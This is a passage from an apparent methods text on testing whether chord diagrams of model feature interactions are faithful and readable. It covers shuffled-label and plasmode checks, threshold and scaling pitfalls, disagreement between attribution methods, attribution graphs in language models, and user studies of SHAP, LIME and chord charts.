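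Simulated features are tidier than real ones, so a chart that passes a test on simulated data may still fail on real data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests methods for auditing language models, avoids this problem by using "plasmode" data. It starts from real answers and builds datasets that keep the real effect of each attribute but contain no interactions. It then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. A chart designer could similarly keep the real features and generate a new outcome in which only chosen pairs interact. The chart fails if it misses a chosen pair whose interaction the model has learned, or if it gives other pairs ribbons of similar width.

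### Shuffling the labels

The designer shuffles the outcome column at random, trains a new model with the same settings, and redraws the chart. Shuffling breaks every link between the features and the outcome but leaves the features and their correlations unchanged. A chart of correlations between features will therefore look exactly the same as before, which shows that it isn't about the model. In a chart of interaction values, the ribbons should shrink to almost nothing.

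Gao and Sun (2026) point out in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, because it also fits noise. Their closest equivalent to a shuffled-label test used simulated data in which features affected the outcome only individually. When they kept every pair whose interaction was at least 2% of the spread of the predictions, boosted trees still produced about three false pairs per run.

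One shuffle could give an unusually quiet or noisy result, so it helps to run perhaps 100 and record the widest ribbon from each, in the original units. The trustworthy ribbons in the real chart are those wider than nearly all of these 100. Comparing against the widest ribbon accounts for the number of pairs. Testing every pair separately would take far more computation. Gao and Sun calculate that confirming three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 features would take about 63,000 retrained models, or five days on their hardware.

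Shuffling makes the test a little too easy, because it removes the individual effects of features along with the interactions, and individual effects can produce false ribbons. Gao and Sun found that in 96% of the false pairs a rival method reported on interaction-free data, both features had effects of their own. The model had spread a little of each feature's curved effect over the pair. A stricter version of the test removes the interactions but keeps the individual effects. It fits a purely additive model to the real data, generates new outcomes from it with added noise, and retrains the original model on those outcomes.

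### What scaling and thresholds hide

The segments fill the circle whatever their total, so a model trained on shuffled labels can still produce an impressive ring. If the pair totals of two models have the same proportions but add up to 2.0 and 0.02, the drawings are identical. With prices in thousands of euros, those sums represent interactions worth €2,000 and €20.

Ciruvis scales its rings this way. Bornelöv and colleagues drew a ring for each of two types of leukaemia, one from 48 rules and the other from 254, and warned against comparing the rings directly because the same width would stand for different numbers of rules. The simplest remedy is to print the total and the spread of the model's predictions next to the ring. For instance, Gao and Sun found that the strongest interaction in French motor insurance data had a strength of 0.151, about a quarter of the predictions' standard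 deviation of 0.591. To compare several models, a designer can also use one scale for all of them and leave the unused part of each ring blank.

Rescaling each pair separately is worse, because it changes the order of the ribbons. Friedman's H², a common interaction statistic, divides a pair's interaction by the total variation in the two features' joint effect. Two features that hardly matter can get a high score, since a tiny number divided by another tiny number can be large. One of Gao and Sun's simulations had 435 pairs, ten of them with planted interactions. Those ten had the largest interactions before the division, but only five were in the top 15 when ranked by H². The other ten places went to pairs of irrelevant features whose interactions were at least 100 times weaker than the weakest planted one.

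A threshold hides small ribbons, which can add up to more than the ribbons shown. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs. If ten pairs have an interaction of 0.5 and the rest have 0.05, a chart that hides everything below 0.1 shows ten ribbons with a total of 5 and leaves out 425 with a total of just over 21. The model looks simple to the viewer because the chart shows only about a fifth of its total interaction strength.

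It also matters whether the threshold is relative or absolute. A chart that shows the ten strongest interactions will have ten ribbons for any model, even one trained on noise. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) builds networks of features from attribution values and by default keeps a pair if each feature is among the other's 10 to 30 strongest partners, so some pairs always remain. Gao and Sun tried a relative rule on neural networks trained on data without interactions, and it kept 403 of 1,225 pairs on average. The typical false pair moved predictions by less than 0.2% of their spread, and an absolute floor of 2% removed nearly all the false pairs. But a floor can also miss real interactions. With boosted trees, the 2% floor found 91% of the planted interactions that were at least that strong, and a 5% floor found only 64%.

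Moradi also suggests filtering out links that could arise by chance. This involves shuffling one feature's attribution values across cases, measuring how strong a link the shuffled values produce, and dropping any edge that isn't stronger. The filter removes flukes, but two features that merely correlate in the data will easily pass it.

### Changing the features

The most direct check is to change the paired features and watch the output, but it is easy to get wrong. The two apartment models from earlier both predict €240,000, one with a joint bonus of €40,000 for size and a park, the other with a separate bonus of €30,000 for each. Removing both features lowers the first model's prediction by €40,000 and the second's by €60,000. The second model's prediction changes more, even though that model has no interaction, because removing both features also removes what each contributes on its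 own.

The designer therefore needs four predictions per case. The joint effect is the original prediction, minus the two predictions with one feature changed, plus the prediction with both changed. In thousands of euros, the first model gives 240 − 200 − 200 + 200 = 40, and the second gives 240 − 210 − 210 + 180 = 0. For each pair of features, the designer can average the absolute value of the joint effect over many cases and plot it against ribbon width. Pairs with wider ribbons should have larger joint effects. If a pair has a wide ribbon but a joint effect near zero, the chart overstates the model's reliance on that pair. If a pair has a large joint effect but no ribbon, the chart has left out an interaction, perhaps because of its threshold.

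If the ribbons show SHAP interaction values computed by ignoring the dependence between features, this check nearly repeats the calculation, because those values average the same kind of difference over many starting points. A match then mainly shows that the software and caption are correct. The check is more informative for charts drawn from rule counts or from correlations between SHAP values.

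Changing features can create impossible cases, so Moradi advises conditioning the replacement values on the other features. When Oh tried something similar on a formula with correlated inputs, taking replacements from the most similar training cases, the method got worse at finding the planted pair. The question isn't settled, so a cautious designer would test the chart with and without conditioning and distrust any ribbon that only one of the tests supports.

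Even a ribbon of the correct width doesn't show how changing the two features would affect the output. Oh gives an example with two features that are each high or low. One model outputs 1 if either feature is high, and we look at a case where both are. Another outputs 1 only if both are high, and we look at a case where one is. The Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases, so the ribbons would have the same width and colour. But in the first case, lowering one feature does nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. In the second, raising the low feature changes the output from 0 to 1. A person who wanted a different decision would therefore need to lower both features in the first case and raise the low one in the second.

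### Retraining the model

Training the same kind of model on fresh data shows which ribbons are wide only by chance. Gao and Sun made this a formal test. They split the data into three parts and train a separate model on each of the first two. For every pair of features, they tabulate the first model's average prediction at each combination of values, then subtract the row and column averages so that only the interaction remains. They make the same table for the second model, taking the other features' values from the third part of the data, and calculate how much of the first table's pattern reappears in the second.

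In the French insurance data, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age and vehicle brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth, and the second model reproduced only 3% of that pair's pattern. If ribbon width were proportional to interaction strength, a chart of the first model would give age and region a ribbon two-fifths as wide as the strongest one. That ribbon would correctly show that the first model treats the two features jointly, which affects the prices it quotes to customers. But it would mislead anyone who took it for a fact about car insurance or about what such models usually learn.

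An interaction can persist after a model is retrained even if it isn't in the process that generated the data. In one simulation, Gao and Sun planted a single interaction between two features and added noisy copies of those features, each with a correlation of 0.9 to its original. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees, their test returned the planted pair and two pairs involving copies. The copies' interactions were about a seventh as strong as the planted one, but they did exist in both models.

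The retraining has to use new data. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, retrained boosted trees on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the SHAP rankings agreed perfectly. But the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so the new seed probably produced the same model. In a separate comparison of models that made the same predictions, 10% of tree pairs and 34% of neural network pairs had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5.

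Thackshanaramana's main experiment compared four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, trained on 24 datasets, using only the cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings from two tree models correlated better (0.68 on average) than rankings from a tree model and logistic regression (0.42). Some of this gap may come from using different explanation software for the two types. The models predicted the same class but not necessarily the same probability, so they could well have been computing different things, in which case their charts ought to differ. A chart drawn from one model therefore can't be used to explain another just because both predict the same class.

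### Comparing attribution methods

Different methods also often disagree about the same model. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) adds that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, three of the best-known methods, frequently contradict one another. LIME fits a simple model around a single case, while Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline.

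Two charts can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to two sources, how a method credits interactions and how it treats correlated features. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, with features grouped in the same way, before comparing how they remove features. If the charts still differ when all these choices match, at least one of them has an estimation error or a bug. Agreement between charts doesn't prove that the model uses the features they show, because two methods that both condition on correlated features could produce the same wide ribbon to a feature that the model never uses, as in the four-feature example.

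In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deliberately built classifiers that discriminated on real people's records but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations looked harmless. Thackshanaramana's results suggest that a company could get a similar effect just by choosing among ordinary models. On census data, for people whom both models put in the same income class, sex was consistently among the three most important features for logistic regression but not for boosted trees. An auditor who saw only the boosted trees' chart would have no reason to ask about sex. Changing a person's recorded sex and rerunning the model would be a better test than reading either chart.

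Faithfulness scores can't settle these disagreements alone, because they also conflict with each other. Most of them remove part of the input or the model and measure the effect, so the result depends on what replaces the missing part. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a part of a network whose output is constant but not zero. If an explanation omits this part and the tester replaces its output with zero, the explanation is likely to get a very bad score. If the tester instead uses the part's output on another input, which is the same constant, the explanation gets a very good score. A benchmark called ROAR retrains the model without the features that a method ranks highest. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* notes that many popular methods did no better than random rankings on this benchmark. But a retrained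 model can use other features that carry the same information, so a poor result doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong about the original model.

A planted structure makes a better test because the correct answer is known, though results on one kind of model may not hold for another. Oh found that H² ranked the planted pairs perfectly on random forests, but its precision was 0.54 on boosted trees and 0.15 on neural networks.

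### Graphs of features inside language models

Researchers also draw networks of features for language models, where "feature" instead means a pattern in the model's internal activity that seems to represent a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million of these features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and described the set as incomplete. An attribution graph links such features for a single prompt and shows how strongly each one influences the next. It also includes "error nodes" for activity the features don't capture.

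*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for how much of the model's computation the readable features account for. Completeness is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or input words instead of error nodes, weighted by how much the node affects the output. Replacement is the share of the paths from input to output that run entirely through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports the most recent general figures, with completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One score can fall much more than the other. When *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact stored in a model and kept the old features, replacement fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06, because the error nodes carried what the features no longer captured.

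High completeness therefore doesn't mean that the features alone could reproduce the model's output. The graph matches the model exactly on a single prompt, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this match relies on the error nodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when features completely replace the activity they are meant to explain, the top prediction matches the original model's on only about half of prompts.

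The graph people see is smaller still, because the full one is too dense to draw. The software prunes it, for example by keeping a fixed share of the total influence at each layer. The pruning procedure in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) then discards everything no longer connected to the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show that a small graph can mislead. They split a small language model's weights into parts and looked for those that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they switched off all but six parts, the probability rose to 0.895, and the graph of those six seemed to explain the prediction neatly, with one path for "female" and another for "a pronoun comes next". But switching off the other parts also removed those that push towards other words. When Bushnaq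 and colleagues instead left some of the other parts partly on, chosen to do the most damage to the prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph pruned to withstand this interference needed 150 parts, and it still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 under the same test.

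## Testing whether people read the chart correctly

People can misread even a chart that matches its model perfectly. The standard test for this is a reading quiz, in which people answer questions whose answers are on the chart. The chart stays on the screen throughout, so they don't have to remember it. The experimenter records whether each answer is right and how long it took.

In the invented table for the four apartment features, the interaction strengths were 6 for area and park, 3 for park and cats, 2 for area and storey, and 1 for area and cats. A quiz on the resulting chord diagram might ask:

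- Does a ribbon join storey and park? (No.)
- Which ribbon is wider, area–storey or area–cats? (Area–storey.)
- How many ribbons does cats have? (Two.)
- Which two features does the widest ribbon join? (Area and park.)
- Which feature has the shortest segment? (Storey.)

These questions require no knowledge of apartments or machine learning, and nobody can dispute the answers. The mistakes also suggest why people misread the chart. Someone who finds the widest ribbon but can't tell which of two thin ones is wider probably needs printed numbers. Someone who counts three ribbons at cats has probably followed a crossing ribbon to the wrong segment.

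### Ribbons between countries

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed quiz on chord diagrams in *CHORDination*. They recruited 112 people at a university and kept 90, dropping those who answered implausibly fast or slowly. The charts showed migration between countries, with arrows for direction. Three groups of 30 people saw charts with 6, 10 and 16 countries respectively. They answered five kinds of question: whether a country or connection was on the chart, which one met some condition, which of two flows was larger, how many connections a country had, and which country or flow was the largest or smallest.

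People who saw 16 countries made the most errors, with a total of about 127, compared with about 50 for the 6-country group and 34 for the 10-country group. These totals are the published averages multiplied by the numbers of people and tasks. The 16-country group did significantly worse than each of the others, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The difference between the 6-country and 10-country groups was not significant. Wang and colleagues also varied the thickness of the outer ring, which had no significant effect on errors, although most people preferred the middle thickness.

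They recommend about 10 segments, but the evidence that 10 is better than 6 is weak. The 10-country group took an average of 31 seconds to check whether something was on the chart, compared with 16 seconds for the 6-country group and 25 for the 16-country group. Each group consisted of different people, and the 10-country group may have made few errors partly because it took more care. The case against 16 is stronger, because the 16-country group was slower at this task and less accurate than the 6-country group.

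Even ten features may be too many for one chart. The practice chart in this experiment had 10 countries and only 11 ribbons, but ten features have 45 pairs, and 16 have 120. Gao and Sun pointed out that a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair, so a chart of interactions will be much more crowded than the practice chart unless the designer hides most of the ribbons.

Comparing two flows took longer than any other task, between 31 and 47 seconds depending on the chart. One participant said of the smaller flows that "mostly it's a guess which one is larger". This is a serious weakness in a chart that shows strength mainly by width.

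Wang and colleagues next tried to make widths and directions easier to read. Five visualization experts helped them choose white tick marks along the inner edge of the ring, and ribbons that fade from origin to destination. Then 24 new participants answered questions on four versions of a ten-country chart: plain, with tick marks, with fading, and with both. Over five tasks, participants made six errors in total on the version with fading alone (0.050 per person and task) and two on each of the other three (0.017). Neither this difference nor the differences in time were significant. Comparing flows, for example, took 28.0 seconds on the plain chart and 26.4 with tick marks.

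The quiz was too easy to detect a benefit from tick marks, so this result doesn't show that they are useless. If 24 people make two errors between them on the plain chart, a better chart can prevent at most two errors. Fourteen of the 24 said that tick marks allowed more accurate comparisons of width, which may be true for harder comparisons than those in the quiz. One person wanted the numbers printed "instead of making me count them", and another noticed that some ribbons were narrower than the gap between ticks. Four people didn't notice the fading at all.

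The experiment involved no machine-learning model, so it tests whether people can read a chord diagram, not whether they learn about a model from one. Migration data is also easier to interpret than feature data. In a chart titled "migration", a ribbon between two countries needs no explanation and a country's total is a number of people, whereas a ribbon between area and park needs a caption and the sum of a feature's interactions is an unfamiliar quantity. Participants could also have answered some questions from general knowledge, for example by guessing that the United States receives the most migrants.

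### Chord diagrams against other layouts

Wang and colleagues adapted their tasks from an experiment in *Showing Flow* (Gutwin, Mairena and Bandi, 2023), which compared chord diagrams with Sankey diagrams, where bands run between columns. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the chord diagrams were less effective. That is a reason to avoid chord diagrams for flows, but a weaker reason to avoid them for interactions, because a Sankey diagram needs a left and a right side. Migration has origins and destinations, but an interaction between two features, such as area and park, has no direction. The designer would have to list every feature in both columns and either draw each band twice or choose a side arbitrarily.

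For relations without a direction, a node-link network is a closer alternative to a chord diagram. *Evaluating Cognitive Load* (Moses, Humayoun and colleagues, 2017) compared a chord diagram with a force-directed layout, a network drawing that tends to place linked points near each other. Two groups, 24 people in total, each used one of the layouts for 18 tasks on a Facebook user's social network of 58 people and 144 connections. The chord group got 88.4% of the scored tasks right, averaging 59 seconds per task, and the force-directed group got 85.7% right, averaging 54 seconds.

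Moses and colleagues conclude that the chord layout is more effective and recommend it for larger datasets, but their results don't support such a firm conclusion. With about a dozen people in each group, a few answers could account for a gap of less than three percentage points, and they report no significance test for accuracy. They also tested only one network, so they couldn't see how either layout performed as the data grew. On the last set of tasks, the chord group did slightly worse (79% against 83%). When looking for patterns, its members also rated the mental effort caused by the display itself higher (4.2 against 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 10), and this difference was significant.

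Two differences may explain why people coped with 58 segments here but had trouble with 16 countries in the other experiment. Moses and colleagues let people zoom in and click on items, which helps a reader follow one ribbon among many, and they asked different questions. A quiz score therefore applies to the chart and controls tested, and a designer who tests an interactive version can't assume that readers will do as well with a printed one.

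Researchers have done even less to test displays of a model's interactions. Five machine-learning experts praised the usability of FINCH, the interaction tool, but five testers are too few to show how often people misread it. If one in three people misread a display, five people chosen at random would all read it correctly about 13% of the time. In *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, few participants correctly read a heat map of two features acting together. Such a heat map shows the output for each combination of values, which is more than a ribbon in a chord diagram shows, so readers have more to get wrong.

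### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Charts of attribution values for single features have had much larger trials. The best for the present purpose is by Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. They trained a model to predict house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, and drew its SHAP values for two houses in three ways:

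- A bar chart gives each feature a bar, which points one way if the feature raised the price and the other way if it lowered it.
- A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, so that the bars lead step by step from the model's average prediction to the prediction for this house.
- A force plot puts all the bars end to end in a single line. Features that raise the price push from one side, features that lower it push from the other, and the two sides meet at the prediction.

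The waterfall and force plots are meant to show additivity, which means that the SHAP values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average. The bar chart contains the same numbers, but readers have to add them up themselves. Collaris and colleagues expected the more elaborate charts to do better.

In the first study, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree each saw two of the three charts, one for each house, and answered nine questions on each. Two basic questions were about which features mattered most or least, four were about sign (whether a feature raised or lowered the price), and three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

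Collaris and colleagues report their results as coefficients from a logistic regression. This is a statistical model that adds up the effects of the chart and the question type on the log-odds scale and then turns the total into a probability. If the total is x, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The starting point is a basic question on a bar chart, with a coefficient of 1.94. Other coefficients are added to it. Sign questions have −2.18, additivity questions have −1.98, and the force plot has −0.74. For an average participant, this gives:

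- Bar chart, basic: x = 1.94, so p = 1 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 87%.
- Bar chart, sign: x = 1.94 − 2.18 = −0.24, so p = 1 / (1 + 1.27) ≈ 44%.
- Bar chart, additivity: x = 1.94 − 1.98 = −0.04, so p = 1 / (1 + 1.04) ≈ 49%.
- Force plot, basic: x = 1.94 − 0.74 = 1.20, so p = 1 / (1 + 0.30) ≈ 77%.

The remaining combinations need one more coefficient, which allows a chart to do better or worse on one type of question than on another. For sign questions on the force plot, it is +0.74, which cancels the chart's penalty and brings the total back to −0.24. The full set of probabilities is:

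| Chart | Basic | Sign | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

These figures average over whether people saw the chart first or second. "Average participant" means someone in the middle of the range of ability, but ability varied widely. On a basic question with a bar chart, someone one standard deviation above the middle would be right about 95% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below about 73%.

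People did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart, by about six percentage points over all nine questions, and took longer to answer basic questions. The waterfall plot's small advantages in the table are not significant, even on additivity, which it was designed to show. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped but also made the chart harder to process, and these effects cancelled out. They tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler and works about as well.

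A chord diagram, like the force plot and unlike the bar chart, packs many quantities into a single shape without a common baseline. A reader can compare two bars by looking at where they end, but has to judge the widths of two ribbons separately. The result is therefore a warning for chord diagrams, but only an indirect one, because no bar in the study joined two features.

Two of the four sign questions required more than reading a bar's direction, so the low scores don't mean that people couldn't tell a bar pointing left from one pointing right. In one, participants had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value doesn't provide that information, but 91% chose a rise or a fall, so at most 9% got it right. The average score on the other three sign questions must then have been roughly 56%. In the second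 of these questions, participants had to identify which features would raise the predicted price if the model ignored them, which meant finding the features that lower the price and reversing their effect.

The format of the questions also lowered some scores. A basic question had four options and one correct answer, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. Questions that asked people to tick all the correct statements out of four were much harder to guess, since there are 15 ways to tick at least one box. One additivity question asked for the "minimal set" of features that would put the price above some figure, with a box for each feature in the dataset. Scores were very low, apparently because many people missed the word "minimal". When Collaris and colleagues ignored that requirement, 52% were correct. They also repeated the analysis without this question and the "cannot tell" question,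 and the differences between the charts hardly changed. The comparison between charts is therefore sound, but the drop from 87% to 44% or 49% is partly due to harder questions.

### A redesign, a second look and some expertise

Some design choices in the SHAP charts seem likely to confuse people. The waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and the force plot puts the features that raise the price on the left, where most charts put negative numbers. Collaris and colleagues flipped the waterfall plot to run from top to bottom, moved the features that raise the price to the right of the force plot, and repeated the study with 279 new people.

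The new designs brought no notable improvement. There was weak, statistically non-significant evidence that the force plot had caught up a little. Scores on basic questions were somewhat lower than before, with a coefficient of −0.46. They were lower even for the bar chart, which nobody had redesigned, so the most likely explanation is a difference between the two groups of participants. If the researchers had tested only the new designs and compared them with the earlier scores, they might have blamed the redesign for the drop. A designer who revises a chord diagram should likewise include the old version in the new test.

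Practice helped people more than redesigning the charts did. In the first study, people did better on basic questions with their second chart than with their first. The coefficient is 0.89, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.4. For a bar chart, this raises the chance of a correct answer from about 82% to 92%. The force plot also did better on additivity questions when it came second. Based on the coefficients, people had about a 34% chance of answering these correctly with a force plot and 52% with a bar chart when each came first, and about 46% with either when it came second. Everyone who saw a force plot second had already used a bar chart or a waterfall plot, and Collaris and colleagues think this may have helped them understand it.

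Whether participants are trained before the test matters for chord diagrams because most people have never used one. Testing people on a single attempt without training may underestimate how well they could read the chart after five minutes, while testing trained readers overestimates how well people understand it when it appears in a report. Wang and colleagues made participants answer practice questions correctly before they could continue, so their low error counts come from people who had just practiced. Collaris and colleagues explained the scenario and the 12 features, but describe no practice round. Whether it is better to train participants depends on how people will come across the chart in real life.

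When Collaris and colleagues combined their two studies, people who said they knew more about AI rated the charts as more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The net effect was a drop of about two percentage points for each step on the knowledge scale. This is too small to matter much in practice, and people rated their own knowledge, but it is evidence against the common practice of testing a chart on a few colleagues who build models and assuming that other people will find it harder. Familiarity with graphs made no significant difference.

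### When the chart prints the answer

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) gave a shorter quiz to 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to give someone a loan. For each applicant, people saw one kind of explanation and answered three questions: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no.

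The main comparison covered six explanations. The LIME display, which combines a bar chart with a table and a bar for the predicted probability, had the highest average score, at 41.2. Next were the SHAP waterfall plot (39.7), the SHAP force plot (38.7) and ELI5, a coloured table of contributions (36.3). Scores were much lower for ceteris-paribus plots (23.9), which are curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies, and for anchors (23.0), which are rules such as "if the temperature is below 30, the prediction is yes".

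People did about as well with the force plot as with the waterfall plot here, but in the housing study they did clearly worse with it than with the other charts. This may be because the loan model had 5 features and the housing model had 12. A single line has room for 5 labelled pieces, but with 12 the smaller ones become hard to find. That would match the result for chord diagrams, where people did well with 6 or 10 countries and worse with 16.

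The four leading explanations all show the direction and size of each feature's effect, while the last two leave readers to work these out. To test whether that caused the gap, Kaufman and colleagues made a second version of the ceteris-paribus plots that displayed the values when people moved the mouse over them. Scores rose by 0.68 standard deviations. If the scores had followed a bell curve exactly, rather than roughly, the average person with the values would have beaten about three-quarters of the people without them.

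The obvious lesson for chord diagrams is to print the numbers on or beside the ribbons. This would solve the problem of comparing thin ribbons, and one participant in the migration study asked for it. But it is less clear that people with the printed values understood the model better. The new version displayed everything the quiz asked for, which was the model's decision and the direction and size of each feature's effect, so correct answers may show only that people could find this information on the chart.

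The questions were also unfair to the ceteris-paribus plots, as Kaufman and colleagues partly acknowledge. Those plots show what the prediction would be if, for example, the applicant were ten years older, which no bar chart of SHAP values can do. The quiz had no question about that, and the plots aren't designed to rank features. With different questions, the ranking of the charts might have been reversed. The choice of questions would also skew a comparison between a chord diagram and a bar chart of single-feature attributions, because questions about pairs of features would favour the chord diagram and questions about single features the bar chart, however well each was drawn. A fair test of the drawing needs two charts of the same numbers, such as a chord diagram and a heat map of one interaction table.

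Some experiments vary the content and the form separately. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of a cancer-risk tool on members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP explanations with simpler ones based on removing a feature, and charts with text. Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues (2025) tested three types of explanation, each in graphical and textual versions. The type of explanation mainly affected people's understanding, while the graphical form mainly affected their confidence. If that holds for charts of feature pairs, what the ribbons measure will matter more for understanding than whether the chart uses ribbons or cells.

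Simplifying a chart seems to have little effect on how well people read it, but it can change their opinion of the model. In another experiment, Kaufman and colleagues made two versions of a new display that combined the most successful elements of the others. One added ceteris-paribus plots when people moved the mouse over a feature, and the other removed the axes. Comprehension differed by only 0.07 standard deviations. The simpler version made people more likely to see the model as biased, by 0.27 standard deviations, although the model was the same. Because the versions differed in both the plots and the axes, we can't tell which mattered.

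Asking people how well they understand is also a poor substitute for quizzing them. In the main comparison, their ratings of their own understanding correlated at only 0.33 with their quiz scores, so the ratings accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

### Writing the questions

Three avoidable faults recur in these quizzes: some questions are too easy, some have answers that people can guess without the chart, and some test more than one thing at once.

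Including comparisons of graded difficulty keeps the quiz from being too easy. A designer can ask which of two ribbons is wider when one is 2, 1.5, 1.2 and then 1.1 times the width of the other, and see where people start to guess. The results show the smallest difference the chart can convey. If readers can reliably tell two ribbons apart only when one is at least 1.2 times as wide as the other, any smaller difference needs a printed number or isn't worth showing. Leaving it out may well be better, because retraining the model on new data can change ribbon widths by more than that.

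People can answer from general knowledge if the chart shows only what they would expect. Collaris and colleagues suspect that some of their participants reasoned that crime lowers house prices and didn't need the chart. In the apartment example, "area and park" is a plausible answer to almost any question about the widest ribbon. To prevent this, the designer could use a model in which the strongest interaction is between storey and cats, or replace the feature names with neutral labels. The designer could also give some people a scrambled chart, with its ribbons reassigned at random, as a control and ask them the same questions. If they answer "area and park" as often as everyone else, people aren't getting that answer from the ribbons.

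Guessing among the options is easier to correct for. Suppose a share k of people can read the answer and the rest pick an option at random, with a chance g of being right. The share of correct answers is then

p = k + (1 − k) × g

which rearranges to

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If 80% of people correctly answer a yes-or-no question about whether a ribbon exists, the estimated share who can read the answer from the chart is k = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 60%. With four options, the same 80% would give k = (0.8 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 73%. The formula assumes that people who can't read the answer guess at random, which is rarely quite true. But it does correct for yes-or-no questions being easier to guess than questions with four options.

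Each question should also test a single skill. "Which features would raise the price if the model ignored them?" requires people to read the sign, reverse it and tick several boxes, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step they got wrong. The designer can ask about the sign first and the reversal in a separate question. If the answer depends on a word like "minimal", that word should stand out, and a small pilot should check that people notice it. Every question should include the option "You cannot tell from this chart", even when it is wrong, so that its presence isn't a hint. The designer should measure separately how often people infer things the chart doesn't show.

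The most important question to ask about a chart of features is "What does the width of a ribbon measure?", which the migration quizzes did not need to include. The options could be how closely two features go together in the data, how much the model's output depends on the two jointly, how often the model's rules mention both, and how important the two features are in total. Readers can find the answer only in the caption, so this question tests the caption as much as the reader. If most people choose the first option for a chart of interaction values, rewriting the caption will help more than changing the colours. The test can include a similar question about what the length of a segment stands for.

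Wang and colleagues timed people until they confirmed the right answer, which mixes the time spent reading the chart with the time spent recovering from a mistake. It is better to record the first answer and its time, and to compare times only among correct answers. The results should show accuracy and time together, since a group can become more accurate by working more slowly. They should also show scores separately for each type of question. In the loan study, 27.8 of the 41.2 points that people earned with LIME came from the question about which features pushed towards yes or no, so the total mostly reflects that one skill. Moving the features to new positions on the ring between questions, as Wang and colleagues did with countries, stops people from learning where to look.

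### A perfect score

Collaris and colleagues used their quiz as a stand-in for understanding the model and assumed that the SHAP values explained it accurately. Either step could give misleading results for a chord diagram. People can correctly answer every question about the correlation chart for the earlier model 3A + 2CD without learning anything about the model.

The faithful chart has one ribbon, which joins C and D. Even on this chart, people can get a perfect score without knowing whether that interaction is positive or negative, or what separate effect A has. They could then only guess the model's output when A is −1 and C and D are both +1.

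## Testing whether people can predict the model

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new case, and the experimenter compares their answers with the actual output to see whether they do better than guessing. In counterfactual simulation, people see a case and the model's output, then predict how the output will change if the input changes.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed both tests, but its counterfactual version required people to say what change would produce a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) instead changed the inputs for people and asked them only to predict the new output, which is easier to mark. It also controlled for several ways people could score well without understanding the model.

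### What people see, and when

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four steps:

1. People study 16 cases, each with the true outcome and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They put these cases away and predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new cases a second time.

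In the counterfactual test, which has no study phase, people see up to 32 cases, each with the true outcome, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case. They predict the model's output for the altered version, then do this again with explanations of the original predictions.

The right answer is always the model's output, even when the model is wrong. One model in this experiment used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was correct for 83% of people. A participant who knew everyone's income but nothing about the model would agree with it 83% of the time. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing cases so that half of the model's predictions were wrong. That participant would then score 50%, the same as tossing a coin. They also made each alteration equally likely to change the prediction or leave it unchanged, so that people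 couldn't do well by always answering "no change".

Even with these controls, people averaged 71% on the census model before they saw any explanations. If people who had seen a chart scored 75%, they would be well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the chart might have added only four points. The test therefore needs a baseline from people who haven't seen the chart.

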